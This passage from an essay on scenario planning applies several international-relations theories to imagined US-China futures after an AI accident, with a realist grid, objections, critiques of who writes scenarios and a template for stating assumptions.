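A realist planner who started from the same accident might choose two other uncertainties for a grid: whether the United States keeps its lead, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

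| | AI favours attack | AI favours defence |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States keeps its lead** | China sabotages American projects before it falls further behind | China protects its own projects and tries to catch up |
| **China draws level** | Both prepare to strike first | Both compete from behind strong defences |

All four futures lie between open conflict and managed rivalry. Using the other theories adds four more:

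- inspections that grow out of accident reports
- restraint without a treaty
- a deal that both leaders want but cannot get approved at home
- years of talks that limit nobody but make surprises rarer

The future in which Washington blames China ends in sabotage, as one of the realist futures does, but here the cause is anger. An early apology might have prevented the sabotage, while stronger defences would not have reduced the anger. An official who had only the realist grid would see little reason to prepare an apology, train inspectors or brief senators.

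The grid also covers different factual assumptions, which the five theories miss. The worked example keeps the initial American lead fixed and leaves out the case where AI clearly favours attack. An author with enough time could rerun the theories with different facts.

### Objections to using several theories

Critics can object that theories of world politics are too loose for each to yield a single future. Patomäki (2010), in *Exploring Possible, Likely and Desirable Global Futures*, answers a similar complaint about an earlier book, which included scenarios of great-power competition like that before 1914. Lars Skålnes had argued that no one can derive a society's future from a theory without pretending that outside events affect it less than they do. Patomäki replies that every system is open only to a degree, and that the near future is more settled than the distant one.

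That is a reason to derive three years instead of thirty, but even over three years each theory allows more than one outcome. A follower of Waltz might have had Washington accept a pause that preserved the balance of power, and the constructivist scenario had two futures because constructivism does not determine who phones whom. Scenario writers therefore have to say which version of a theory they used and what they added to it. They could also give the same facts to several teams for each theory. If the realist teams' futures differed from one another as much as from the institutionalist teams' futures, the theory would be contributing little.

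Theories also overlap, as Keohane's does with realism and Qin's with Wendt's. In the worked example, the realist future and the two-level game both end in managed rivalry. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes a way to sort every possible outcome in a field into classes that do not overlap, which would stop an author from counting one outcome twice. But sorting only by outcome would hide that better defences would help in the realist future, while the treaty in the two-level game needed Senate support before voters lost interest. Authors can sort futures by outcome to look for gaps, and keep two with the same outcome if they call for different policies.

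Authors can derive many scenarios and publish only a few, which addresses a third complaint, that nobody can use so many. The Norwegian team, for example, turned twenty partial scenarios into five. The worked example has six futures for one accident, and with three kinds of event and two speeds of AI progress it would have 36, more than most readers would finish. An official deciding whether to train inspectors needs only enough futures to see when inspectors would be useful and when they would not.

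The hardest objection to answer is that six scenarios of equal length look equally likely. *Comparing Political Futures* notes that planners avoid the dispute over prediction by claiming only that their scenarios are possible. But readers will still judge how likely each one is, and the Norwegian evaluation suggests that a vivid story may mislead them.

Patomäki judges how likely his scenarios are and revises those judgements as events unfold. He uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and did so after the election of Barack Obama and the financial crisis of 2008. In the worked example, suppose an author thinks the realist future is four times as likely as the relational one. Talks then continue for a year without results, despite a quarrel over chips. If the author gave this a 20% chance in the realist future and an 80% chance in the relational one, the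 two futures should now seem equally likely. These numbers are only judgements, but readers can dispute them once they are published.

### Who gets to imagine the future

Scholars of critical security studies examine who decides what counts as a threat and who benefits from that decision. *Sharpening the Tools of Foresight Analysis and Scenario Planning* (2026), an article in the journal *Alternatives*, applies this field to scenario planning. Anna Leander had already made a related criticism of Patomäki's scenarios, arguing that scenarios presented as science carry an authority that can narrow what people imagine. RE-ENGAGE, a European research project on Eastern Europe and the Western Balkans, likewise treats claims to see the future as a form of power, and asks whose interests they advance and whom they leave "futureless".

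The worked example is open to this criticism. Nearly all its decision-makers belong to the American or Chinese elite. The families of the 300 dead and the Taiwanese engineers who make the chips have no say. Four of the theories come from American universities, and Qin used to head the university that trains China's diplomats. Adding theories has widened the range of things powerful governments might do without changing whose actions matter.

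Under all five theories, the accident is also a matter between rival states. Air crash investigators treat a crash as a safety problem and publish their findings so that airlines everywhere can learn from them. None of the five theories produced a future in which engineers and victims' families won the same treatment for AI accidents, though it would belong in the set.

Patomäki replies to Leander that scenarios are also exercises in moral philosophy and imagination, and that scenario writers should examine themselves critically. As a more practical remedy, RE-ENGAGE plans to involve partners from the regions it studies, show where their visions of the future conflict, and test policies from several social positions. An AI project could ask Taiwanese engineers or hospital managers to rewrite the three years after the accident.

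Wider participation has limits, as the Norwegian project shows. About 70 people supplied ideas, but a small team wrote the final scenarios and felt free to start over. An author who invites outsiders should therefore say who decided the final text.

### A statement of assumptions

Authors could attach a short statement to any scenario set by completing the sentences in the left column. The right column shows them completed for the realist grid, with invented probabilities and dates.

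| Sentence to complete | Example: the realist grid |
|---|---|
| We derived these futures from … | Mearsheimer's version of realism |
| We treat these actors as having one mind: … | The United States and China |
| We assume that they want … | Survival, and more power than their rival |
| We assume that these aims could change if … | Nothing changes them before 2031 |
| We expect rivals to keep an agreement if … | It matches the balance of power and they can detect cheating |
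| We gave no active role to … | Companies, voters and all other countries |
| Our coordination axis runs from … to … | Open conflict to managed rivalry |
| We left out … because … | A binding treaty, because we think it has less than a 5% chance |
| We think the likeliest future is … | Competition behind strong defences with the United States ahead, at about 40% |
| We would extend the axis if … | Both governments admitted inspectors to their largest data centres by the end of 2029 |
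| The people who chose and edited the scenarios were … | Four American defence analysts |
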